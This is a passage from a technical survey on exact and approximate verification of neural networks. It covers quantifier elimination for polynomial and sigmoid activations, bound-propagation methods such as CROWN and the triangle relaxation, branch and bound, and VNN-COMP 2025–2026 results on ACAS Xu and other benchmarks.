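A ReLU network with linear conditions on its inputs and outputs gives a linear formula once the state of every ReLU is fixed. The formula is no longer linear if the network uses a curved activation function, such as z² or the sigmoid. Even with a ReLU network, the formula can be nonlinear if the property contains products of variables. For example, a car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so a condition for safe braking is quadratic. Whether quantifier elimination still works depends on which functions the formula contains.

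### A quadratic range by hand

Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and one hidden neuron that squares its weighted sum, a = (x − 1/2)². If the output is y = a − 1/4, then y = x² − x, and the range formula is

∃x (0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1 ∧ x² − x − y = 0).

The quadratic equation has the solutions x = (1 ± √(1 + 4y))/2, which are real exactly when y ≥ −1/4. Both lie at distance √(1 + 4y)/2 from the middle of the box, so they are inside it exactly when √(1 + 4y) ≤ 1, that is, when y ≤ 0. The exact range is therefore [−1/4, 0]. The output is 0 at both ends of the box and reaches its minimum in the middle, whereas a linear function would reach both extremes at the ends.

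Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) gets the same result without solving for x, by finding the values of y where solutions merge or cross a boundary of the box. The two solutions merge when 1 + 4y = 0, at y = −1/4. Putting x = 0 or x = 1 into the equation gives y = 0. These two values divide the y-axis into five cells, and testing one sample from each is enough.

| Cell | Sample y | Solutions x | Any in the box? |
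|---|---|---|---|
| y < −1/4 | −1 | none | no |
| y = −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 | yes |
| −1/4 < y < 0 | −3/16 | 1/4 and 3/4 | yes |
| y = 0 | 0 | 0 and 1 | yes |
| y > 0 | 2 | −1 and 2 | no |

If an enclosure is enough, there is a much cheaper method. On the interval from 0 to 1, one can write the polynomial as

x² − x = 0 · (1 − x)² + (−1/2) · 2x(1 − x) + 0 · x².

On [0, 1], the three factors (1 − x)², 2x(1 − x) and x² are never negative and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the polynomial's Bernstein coefficients, 0, −1/2 and 0, and must lie in [−1/2, 0]. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) uses Bernstein coefficients in the same way to bound ReLU networks, after enclosing each ReLU between two polynomials. In this example the upper bound is exact, but the lower bound is −1/2 instead of −1/4. Splitting the box at x = 1/2 makes both bounds exact.

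### Polynomial activations

A network with only polynomial activations can be expressed in Tarski's theory of real arithmetic. If every neuron squares its sum, no neuron branches, and substitution can remove all the hidden variables, but the degree doubles with every hidden layer. A network with the shape of ACAS Xu (five inputs, six hidden layers) would have outputs of degree 64, and a polynomial of that degree in five variables can have more than 11 million terms. Keeping the hidden variables would hold the degree at 2 but leave CAD with hundreds of variables, far too many for a doubly exponential method.

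Complexity theory also suggests that polynomial activations are harder to verify than ReLUs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites results by Wurm that exact verification is ∃ℝ-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation, that is, as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it is no harder than this and probably easier.

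*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) measures the difficulty of computing the exact distance from a reference input to the nearest point where the label changes. If distance is Euclidean, this is the largest safe δ. At the nearest point, the line to the reference input is perpendicular to the boundary between the labels. This condition gives a system of polynomial equations, and one of its real solutions must be the nearest point. The measure of difficulty is the number of solutions, including complex ones, which is called the Euclidean distance degree.

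For one hidden layer of squaring neurons with generic weights, this degree is 2m, where m is the number of inputs or of hidden neurons, whichever is smaller. With five inputs, that is at most 10. For s hidden layers, each at least as wide as the n inputs, it is

D · (1 + (D − 1) + … + (D − 1)ⁿ⁻¹), where D = 2ˢ.

For the ACAS Xu shape, this comes to about a billion. Most solutions are probably complex and so irrelevant to the answer. For infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the expected number of real solutions grows roughly like the square root of the total number of solutions as the degree of the activation increases. Their algorithm still has to follow the complex solutions. It uses homotopy continuation, which starts from a system with known solutions and tracks them numerically while gradually changing that system into the one to be solved.

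Tracking can lose solutions, as Alexandr and colleagues found when they followed more paths than a structured problem needed. If the lost solution is the nearest boundary point, the computed radius is too large and overstates the network's robustness. Symbolic elimination would avoid this risk. Alexandr and colleagues use it on networks with two inputs and two hidden neurons to find where the number of real solutions changes, but call it infeasible for the same task on their small attention modules. They leave scaling to much larger networks as an open problem. Training might help, since adding a penalty simplified the decision boundary of one small quadratic network and reduced its Euclidean distance degree from 4 to 2.

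### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and tanh is also a quotient of exponentials. Polynomial constraints alone cannot describe either function exactly. The encoding therefore needs a symbol for the exponential function, which Tarski's theory lacks.

With this symbol, some formulas have no quantifier-free equivalent. The extended theory has a weaker property, model-completeness, which means that every formula is equivalent to one whose only quantifiers are "there exists". This doesn't help with ranges, because a range formula already has this form. Tarski also asked whether an algorithm could at least decide every formula without free variables. This question, known as Tarski's exponential function problem, has been open since the 1950s.

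The difficulty is deciding exact equality. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a sigmoid network's output stays below 1500 on a box of inputs. Increasingly precise bounds on the maximum will eventually settle the question unless the maximum is exactly 1500. In that case no finite precision is enough, and the engineer would need a way to decide whether two expressions containing exponentials are equal.

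Schanuel's conjecture would supply this knowledge. It states that if none of the numbers z₁, …, zₙ is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. Roughly, the only equalities are those that follow from rules such as eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃeᵇ. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that the theory with exponentials is decidable if the conjecture is true. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) showed that properties of sigmoid networks can be written in this theory, so verifying them is also decidable if the conjecture is true.

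For one hidden layer, they prove decidability without the conjecture by replacing each input x with a variable such as u = e⁻ˣ. The neuron a = σ(2x) then becomes a = 1/(1 + u²), which is the polynomial constraint a(1 + u²) = 1. As x rises from 0 to 1, u falls from 1 to 1/e, and a rises from 1/2 to e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88. The method fails at a second hidden layer because that layer takes exponentials of the activations.

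The theorem requires eᵇ to be rational for every bias b in the hidden layer, and a similar condition applies to the limits of the box. Ivanov and colleagues consider this mild because one can adjust a network slightly to satisfy it. But e to a non-zero rational power is never rational, so a network with ordinary stored biases, which are rational, qualifies only if they are all 0. The condition seems avoidable, however. If the biases and limits are rational, all the constants are whole-number powers of one number t = e^(1/N), for a suitable whole number N. One can treat t as a free variable, eliminate the other variables and then substitute the value of t. The result contains only polynomials in t with whole-number coefficients. Since t is not a root of any such polynomial except the zero polynomial, computing t to enough decimal places always determines their signs.

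Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove a connection in the other direction. They consider networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1). A complete verifier for such networks would solve Tarski's problem. Their proof first builds the natural logarithm out of the activation functions. For x ≥ 1, ln x is NLReLU(x − 1), and for x between 0 and 1,

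ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

A verification query can express the inverses of σ and tanh by asking for an a with σ(a) = x and a b with tanh(b) = x. Since ln(pq) = ln p + ln q, the logarithm can be used to define multiplication, and the logarithm and multiplication together define the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that deciding the theory with this function is enough to decide the theory with the full exponential.

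The proof depends on NLReLU, which few networks use, so it doesn't rule out a complete verifier for networks with only sigmoids, even if Tarski's problem has no solution. Isac and colleagues hope to remove this dependence. They also note that computing the output range to within an error of ε is NP-complete. Undecidability, if confirmed, would therefore matter only for properties that hold or fail with no margin.

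Practical tools compute an enclosure of the output range rather than the exact range. Verisig uses the fact that g(t) = σ(tz) satisfies the differential equation dg/dt = z·g·(1 − g), starts at 1/2 and equals σ(z) at t = 1. It turns each layer into a set of such equations and uses Flow\* to enclose their solutions. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig to check that a controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons gets an underpowered car up a hill with a reward of at least 90. They divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and proved the property on 12, in 8 to 24 minutes each. The proof failed on the last interval, where a simulation from one endpoint gave a reward of only 88. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) instead replaces curved activations with piecewise linear functions of known error, so that verifiers for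 ReLU networks can be used.

One can also change the activation function. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) proposes substitutes with exact polynomial descriptions for tanh and for softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU. A simple function of this kind is a = (x + √(x² + 1))/2, which approaches 0 for large negative x and approaches x for large positive x. It is the only positive solution of 4a(a − x) = 1, so a network built from it stays within Tarski's theory, though polynomial elimination still requires a lot of computation.

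### A fuzzy-logic controller

The 2021 ReLIC paper contains an experiment on a non-linear model, which is a fuzzy-logic controller, not a neural network. The controller has four real inputs, and linear conditions on them select which of 54 fourth-order polynomials computes the output. Ren and colleagues wanted to check two properties, one of which was that the output always stays between −1 and 1.

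Ren and colleagues used JKind, a model checker that normally passes its queries to SMT solvers such as Z3. None of these solvers terminated on this problem, so they connected JKind to Redlog to use quantifier elimination instead. This version proved one property and found a counterexample to the other in under 16 seconds on a laptop, and each query took Redlog less than a second.

The result shows that quantifier elimination can succeed on polynomial problems where the SMT solvers available in 2021 failed. However, the problem may be easier than "fourth-order" suggests. In the one polynomial that Ren and colleagues print, the highest term is the product x₁x₂x₃x₄, and no variable is squared. The polynomial is therefore linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so it suits virtual substitution well. Its maximum and minimum over a box also occur at corners. If all 54 polynomials have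 this form and each applies on a box, evaluating 54 × 16 = 864 corners would settle the bounds. The controller also has no hidden layers, so the experiment provides little evidence about networks with polynomial activations.

### Polynomial conditions on ReLU networks

The most developed method for polynomial properties is for piecewise linear networks. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) study networks that control physical systems, such as a cruise control that must keep a car from hitting the one in front. They start from a proof that the system stays safe for an unlimited time if the controller always chooses from a set of allowed actions. The proof is in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with physical processes. For cruise control, full braking is always allowed, while whether other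 accelerations are allowed depends on distance and speed.

VerSAILLE turns a safety proof for a controlled system into a condition on the network alone. The network must choose an allowed action in every state that the proof covers. If it does, the safety guarantee holds for the system it controls. The condition usually contains polynomials and a complicated mixture of "and" and "or", which ordinary network verifiers do not accept.

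The second method, Mosaic, breaks the condition into queries that they do accept:

1. It divides the inputs into regions according to which constraints apply, and collects all the forbidden outputs for each region in one query.
2. It encloses each polynomial constraint between piecewise linear ones and passes the linear queries to a complete verifier.
3. If the verifier finds a possible violation, Mosaic takes the surrounding region in which no neuron changes state. The network is linear there, so its outputs can be replaced by linear expressions in the inputs.
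4. An SMT solver checks the original polynomial condition on that region exactly.

For example, let y = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and suppose the property is y ≤ x² + 1/4. One can bound x² from below by 0 and by the line 2x − 1. At x = 1/2 both bounds are 0, so the linear query checks whether y ≤ 1/4, and the property appears violated because y is 1/2. For x between 0 and 1, the neuron is active and y = x, so a real violation there would need x² − x < −1/4. The range of x² − x worked out by hand above is [−1/4, 0], so the violation is not real.

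The exact step has only the network's inputs as variables, so the doubly exponential part of the worst-case bound depends only on the number of inputs. Applying CAD to the whole encoding would make that part depend on the number of neurons too. Mosaic gives a yes/no answer, but one could use the same division to compute exact ranges of polynomial quantities by eliminating the inputs separately on each linear region.

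Teuber and colleagues tested their tool, N³V, on networks for vertical collision avoidance, which have six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs and choose among nine advisories. The test covered the full input range for intruders in level flight, where three quantities vary: relative height, the aircraft's own vertical speed, and the time until a near collision.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Time | Violating regions | First violation found after |
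|---|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none | – |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none | – |
| descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
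| strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

In one of the violations, the network changed the advisory from a climb to a strong descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The "do not climb" result required the exact step, because the linear enclosures alone had produced false alarms. Because Mosaic divided the inputs first, it produced 19,000 queries, whereas expanding the condition naively could have produced up to 39 trillion.

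The two "safe" verdicts do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, which Teuber and colleagues left out, as earlier work had done. A less exhaustive search with climbing or descending intruders found violations for both networks as well.

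## Comparing exact ranges with bound propagation

Most verification tools use bound propagation, which computes bounds that contain the exact output range but may be wider. It is fast enough for networks about ten thousand times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Its most common form is also an elimination procedure, applied to a simplified version of the network.

The example network is small enough to show how much precision each variant loses. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and computes

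h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x + 1/2), y = h₁ − h₂.

Quantifier elimination gave the exact range [−1/2, 0].

### Intervals and symbolic intervals

Interval propagation stores only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and treats the neurons in a layer as independent. In the example, h₁ lies in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 3/2], so the method bounds y by [−3/2, 1]. This interval is five times as wide as the exact range because h₁ and h₂ both depend on the same x.

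ReluVal, the 2018 tool from the comparison with the Honeywell prototype, reduces this problem with symbolic intervals. It bounds each neuron's value below and above with linear expressions in the inputs instead of numbers. Suppose x runs only from 0 to 1, so that both neurons are active. Plain intervals give [−3/2, 1/2] for y. Symbolic intervals give h₁ = x and h₂ = x + 1/2, so the x terms cancel and y is exactly −1/2. The expressions are exact as long as no neuron switches between active and inactive over the input range.

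On the full box, both neurons branch. For a branching neuron, ReluVal replaces the lower expression with 0 and usually the upper expression with its largest value. The resulting bounds no longer depend on x, so the output range is again [−3/2, 1]. ReluVal therefore relies on splitting the input box until few neurons branch.

### The triangle relaxation

A branching neuron need not lose its link to the inputs completely. Let its weighted sum z lie between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. The graph of a = max(0, z) runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). Joining its two ends with a straight line gives a triangle that contains the whole graph:

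a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the triangle relaxation, which *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) calls the Δ-relaxation. It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, so no convex relaxation that uses only z and a can be tighter.

For the example network, the upper lines are

h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, h₂ ≤ 3(x + 1)/4.

Replacing every ReLU with its triangle relaxation removes all the disjunctions and leaves a linear program whose size grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Minimising and maximising y gives the interval [−3/4, 1/4]. The maximum, 1/4, occurs at x = −1/2, with h₁ = 1/4 and h₂ = 0, although the real h₁ is 0 there. The minimum, −3/4, occurs at x = 0, with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 3/4, although the real h₂ is 1/2.

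To construct a neuron's triangle, a tool needs l and u, which it usually gets by propagating bounds through the earlier layers. Loose bounds make the triangle larger than necessary. At z = 0, where the true activation is 0, the triangle for h₁ allows values up to 1/2. With the looser bounds l = −2 and u = 2, it would allow values up to 1.

### Back-substitution

Solving linear programs for thousands of neurons is slow. DeepPoly and CROWN, two methods from 2018 and 2019, use back-substitution instead. They keep the triangle's upper line but replace its two lower sides with a single line through the origin:

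λz ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1.

To bound y = h₁ − h₂ from above, one replaces h₁ with its upper line, because it has a positive coefficient, and h₂ with its lower line, because it has a negative one. This gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − λ(x + 1/2).

The right-hand side now depends only on the input, and a linear function on a box is largest at an end of each input's interval. With λ = 1, the right-hand side is −x/2 and its maximum is 1/2. With λ = 1/2, x cancels and the bound is 1/4. A deeper network needs more rounds of substitution, each expressing the current layer in terms of the one before it, until only the inputs remain.

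Each slope λ can take any value between 0 and 1 and still give a valid bound. The table compares several choices for the example network.

| Method | Slope for h₁ | Slope for h₂ | Enclosure of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain intervals | – | – | [−3/2, 1] |
| back-substitution, flat lower lines | 0 | 0 | [−3/2, 1] |
| back-substitution, steepest lower lines | 1 | 1 | [−1, 1/2] |
| back-substitution, lower lines parallel to the upper ones | 1/2 | 3/4 | [−1, 3/8] |
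| back-substitution, best lower lines | 3/4 | 1/2 | [−3/4, 1/4] |
| linear program with triangles | – | – | [−3/4, 1/4] |
| quantifier elimination | – | – | [−1/2, 0] |

An earlier method, Fast-Lin, uses parallel lines. DeepPoly chooses a slope of 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. This slope is 1 for h₂, while the two choices tie for h₁. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent. On this example, it could reach the best slopes in the table.

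### Why this is a restricted form of elimination

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that back-substitution can be interpreted as Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable by pairing each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. In the example, the best lines give

3x/4 ≤ h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2,
(x + 1/2)/2 ≤ h₂ ≤ 3(x + 1)/4.

The output equation removes h₂, since h₂ = h₁ − y. That leaves two lower bounds on h₁, namely 3x/4 and y + (x + 1/2)/2, and two upper bounds, (x + 1)/2 and y + 3(x + 1)/4. Pairing them gives four inequalities:

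- y + (x + 1/2)/2 ≤ (x + 1)/2, which means y ≤ 1/4;
- 3x/4 ≤ y + 3(x + 1)/4, which means y ≥ −3/4;
- 3x/4 ≤ (x + 1)/2, which means x ≤ 2;
- y + (x + 1/2)/2 ≤ y + 3(x + 1)/4, which means x ≥ −2.

The conditions on x only require each neuron's lower line to stay below its upper line, which is always true in the box. One upper bound and one lower bound on y remain. Back-substitution skips the useless pairs and chooses each bound by the sign of the coefficient. Each step replaces one inequality with another, so the number of inequalities never grows.

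With the full triangles, the number of inequalities does grow. Each neuron has two lower bounds, 0 and z, so there are two possible replacements wherever the calculation requires a lower bound. In the example, they give y ≤ (x + 1)/2 and y ≤ −x/2, and eliminating x from this pair gives y ≤ 1/4. With 20 such neurons, there could be 2²⁰ inequalities, which is more than a million.

A single lower line avoids the doubling because λz is a weighted average of the two lower bounds. Setting λ = 1/2 for h₂ averages the two inequalities for y in advance, which gives y ≤ 1/4. With the right slopes, this method gives a bound as tight as the linear program's, provided both use the same l and u for every neuron. The reason is linear programming duality, by which some weighted combination of the constraints always proves the best possible bound.

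So the gap between [−3/4, 1/4] and the exact range comes from replacing the ReLUs with triangles before the elimination starts, not from keeping too few inequalities. Full quantifier elimination avoids this gap by keeping both cases of every ReLU.

### The limit of single-neuron relaxations

In 2019, Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of methods cannot produce tighter bounds than the triangle's linear program. Better slopes can bring back-substitution closer to this limit but not past it. They called the limit the convex relaxation barrier, and their experiments showed that it can severely limit how many properties such methods prove. For the example network, the barrier is [−3/4, 1/4].

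One way past it is to relax several neurons together. Since x is always less than x + 1/2, h₁ can never exceed h₂. And since the two sums differ by 1/2, h₂ can never exceed h₁ by more than 1/2. The inequalities

h₁ ≤ h₂, h₂ ≤ h₁ + 1/2

therefore hold for every input, and together they give −1/2 ≤ y ≤ 0. The triangles do not imply them, because each triangle constrains only one neuron. Multi-neuron relaxations such as kPoly add inequalities of this kind for small groups of neurons. The difficulty is choosing the groups and finding the inequalities quickly enough. Relaxing the whole network at once in the tightest possible way would be no easier than solving the original problem.

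Tjandraatmadja and colleagues get past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle bounds a neuron's activation using only its weighted sum, whereas their relaxation also uses the limits on each input to the sum. Take a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both inputs between 0 and 1. The sum lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle allows a ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 it allows a = 1/2, but the true value is 0. Their relaxation requires a ≤ x₁ and a ≤ x₂, which force a = 0 at that point. They prove that the difference between the two upper bounds can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Their relaxation would not help with the example network, because each neuron there has only one input and the two relaxations are then the same.

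In their relaxation, a neuron with d non-zero weights can need up to ⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉) upper-bound inequalities, where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up and C counts the ways to choose that many of the d inputs. For the 50 inputs of a typical ACAS Xu neuron, that is more than 3 × 10¹⁵. A tool doesn't have to write them all down, because an algorithm can find the inequality that a given point violates most in time proportional to d, or establish that there is none. The tool can therefore solve a loose relaxation, add an inequality that the solution violates, and solve again.

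Inequalities added in this way are called cutting planes. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used them in a method based on linear programming and in a faster one based on back-substitution. In their experiments, the faster method verified more than any method limited by the barrier could have. It was also competitive with kPoly, which needs more computation.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem is the more general remedy. Suppose we split the example by the state of h₁, that is, by the sign of x.

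For x ≤ 0, h₁ is 0 and y = −h₂. The sum of h₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so its triangle gives 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2. Since x ≤ 0, h₂ is at most 1/2 and y lies in [−1/2, 0]. For x ≥ 0, both neurons are active and y is exactly −1/2. The union of the two ranges is [−1/2, 0], which is the exact range. Finding it takes one split and doesn't require considering all four activation cases.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. It first bounds the whole problem. If that bound doesn't settle the property, it splits the problem in two, either by fixing the state of one branching neuron or by cutting an input's interval, and bounds each part separately. It discards every part whose bound proves the property and splits the others again. Running the network on promising inputs may also produce a counterexample, which ends the search.

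α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier of this kind, combines branch and bound with back-substitution on graphics processors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce its developers' description. It uses α-CROWN to improve the slopes and adds cutting planes to tighten the bounds. The β in its name refers to a way of using the conditions that come from splits. In the example, suppose the tool has fixed x ≤ 0 but still uses the old upper line for h₂. Then y ≥ −3(x + 1)/4, and back-substitution over the original box gives −3/2, at x = 1, which the split has already excluded. Since x ≤ 0, however, adding βx with a positive β can only lower the right-hand side, so

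y ≥ −3(x + 1)/4 + βx

is still valid. With β = 3/4, x cancels and the bound improves to −3/4. Recomputing the limits of h₂ for this part of the box is still necessary to reach −1/2. In 2025 the developers added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which tightens the limits of hidden neurons during the search. They report that it cut the running time by more than half on some networks for control systems.

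With branching, α,β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors. Each split fixes one neuron as active or inactive, and once all are fixed, the network is linear on that subproblem and needs no relaxation. In the worst case, the search must examine every activation case, as quantifier elimination does. In practice, bound propagation, which may be inconclusive on its own, can let the search skip most of these cases. For example, if the property is y ≤ 1/2, the bound of 1/4 computed before any split already proves it.

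### Results from the verification competitions

VNN-COMP compares verifiers every year on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer within the time limit earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Each benchmark's scores are then scaled so that the best tool gets 100.

α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Kaulen and colleagues report 1,566.9 points for it out of a possible 1,600 in the regular track of 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Both competition reports conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

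Vibecheck, which was new in 2026, also combines bound propagation with branch and bound. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances. Four properties apply to all 45 networks, and six others apply to one network each. The time limit is 116 seconds. The table shows how many instances each tool solved.

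| Tool | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Wrong answers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | 186 | 0 |
| CORA | 183 | 184 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 | 0 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183 | 1 |
| Bright | – | 179 | 0 |
| ACT | – | 178 | 3 |
| NNV | 110 | 177 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 161 | 157 | 0 |
| n2v | – | 118 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 92 | 0 |
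| Agate | – | 85 | 46 |

Agate's wrong answers came from a bug in its handling of counterexamples. SuperSimple's results are more informative because Konstantin Kaulen wrote it as a simple baseline. It searches for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN, with the same library that α,β-CROWN uses, but it never branches. SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu instances in which the property holds, and α,β-CROWN proved all 139.

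Branching matters less on some other networks. SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 true properties of a set of malware classifiers. On a benchmark of image classifiers, it proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

The running times can be roughly compared with those from the Honeywell experiment. Ladner and colleagues number the ACAS Xu instances without naming the properties, but the pattern of verdicts strongly suggests that the first 45 test φ₁, the limit of 1500 on the "clear of conflict" score, on each network in turn. If so, PyRAT proved φ₁ on every network in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each, or a little over 70 seconds in total. On N₁,₁, PyRAT took 2.06 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 2.37, while the Honeywell prototype needed 2,624 seconds of computation. SuperSimple did not prove φ₁ on any of the 45 networks.

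The hardware is seven years newer, but that alone is unlikely to account for a factor of more than a thousand. Graphics processors do not explain the difference, since nnenum proved the same instance in 0.99 seconds on a machine without one. The competition times leave out start-up, which took 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 7.5 for PyRAT.

Some ACAS Xu instances are still hard. Eight of the 13 tools failed on one that α,β-CROWN solved in 12.9 seconds and nnenum in 67 seconds. This instance appears to pair the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score with a network for which the property is true.

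The benchmark called ReluSplitter is a useful test of methods whose cost depends on branching neurons. It rewrites a network so that neurons which used to be linear now branch, without changing what the network computes. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, then

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

and both new neurons branch. The exact output range stays the same, but every rewrite like this would bring Redlog closer to its limit of about eight. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, some of which use the original networks. SuperSimple solved 52.

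The largest network in 2026 was again the image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the entire image. But size alone does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Another benchmark uses six much smaller image classifiers, trained to be easier to verify. Its designer chose 60 properties of varying difficulty, including some that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and no other tool solved more than 33. For a set of traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons mostly output only −1 or 1, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties.

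### From yes/no answers to ranges

In each instance of these benchmarks, the tool reports whether a specified violation exists and does not have to compute an output range. The benchmark closest to range computation uses networks with two inputs and one output, and each property compares the output with a randomly chosen number. Five tools solved all 32 instances, although one, SobolBox, does not prove its "holds" verdicts. Repeatedly testing whether the output can exceed a given number could find the range by bisection.

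The Honeywell prototype's enclosure [−522.12, 1453.19] would be a suitable starting point for φ₁ on N₁,₁. Narrowing each end to within 0.01 would take 18 queries, so both ends would take 36 queries, or 72 seconds at two seconds per query.

But two seconds per query is probably too optimistic. Proving that the output stays below a threshold is easy when the threshold is far above the true maximum, because even loose bounds suffice. As the threshold approaches the maximum, branch and bound has to split every region where the output comes close to the threshold. In the example network, y ≤ 1/2 needs no split, but y ≤ 0 needs one. The fast proofs of φ₁ establish only that the score cannot reach 1500, so we cannot infer from them how long it would take to find the network's highest score.

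Branch and bound can also search for the maximum directly. It tracks the highest output found by running the network and the highest upper bound among the remaining subproblems, and the maximum always lies between them. In the example, running the network at x = −1 gives y = 0, and the upper bound before splitting is 1/4. After the split, neither part has an upper bound above 0, so the maximum is exactly 0. The same procedure gives a minimum of −1/2. For a larger network, one could stop the search at any time and still have a valid enclosure of the output range, with a limit on how much wider it is than the exact range, whereas Redlog returned nothing when it timed out.

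The competition results are also weaker evidence for correctness than for speed. The organisers accept a "holds" verdict unless another tool provides a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT may have been better at this task. However, the benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. In a search for a range, a single false "holds" would place the upper end below the true maximum, and the search would continue in the wrong interval with every later query.

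## Choosing between quantifier elimination and other exact methods

Several methods besides quantifier elimination analyse ReLU networks exactly. They all have to deal with the same combinations of active and inactive neurons, but some return a yes/no answer, some the two ends of a range, and some the whole joint output set. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on which of these results the user needs.

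### Yes or no: SMT search

Reluplex, the verifier from the early ACAS Xu experiments, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a value that satisfies the equations but may lie outside the variable's limits. It then repeatedly picks a variable outside its limits and moves it back by changing others that still have room to change. If none has room, the constraints have no solution. Katz and colleagues added ReLUs to this procedure by letting an activation temporarily differ from max(0, z) and repairing the mismatches one at a time. If the repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, first assuming that a neuron is active and later that it is inactive.

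Suppose we ask whether y can reach 1/10 in the example network, where y = h₁ − h₂, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1/2). The linear constraints alone allow x = 0, h₁ = 1/10 and h₂ = 0. To repair h₁, the solver could raise x to 1/10, but then h₂ has to be 3/5. Keeping y at 1/10 now requires h₁ = 7/10, which no longer matches x, and the next repair pushes the values higher still. A single split on h₁ ends these repairs and shows that y cannot reach 1/10. If h₁ is inactive, y = −h₂, which cannot be positive. If h₁ is active, x is at least 0, so h₂ is active too and y = −1/2.

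In the experiments of Katz and colleagues, the solver could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which made the search space at least ten times smaller. Marabou, which builds on Reluplex, also answers yes/no questions. One normally uses bisection to get a range from such a tool. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) also mentions MarabouOpt, an extension that optimises an output directly.

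### The two ends of a range: mixed-integer optimisation

Mixed-integer linear programming can find the minimum and maximum of an output without bisection. Let a neuron's weighted sum z lie between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. The standard encoding, known as big-M, adds a variable t that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·t, a ≤ z − l·(1 − t).

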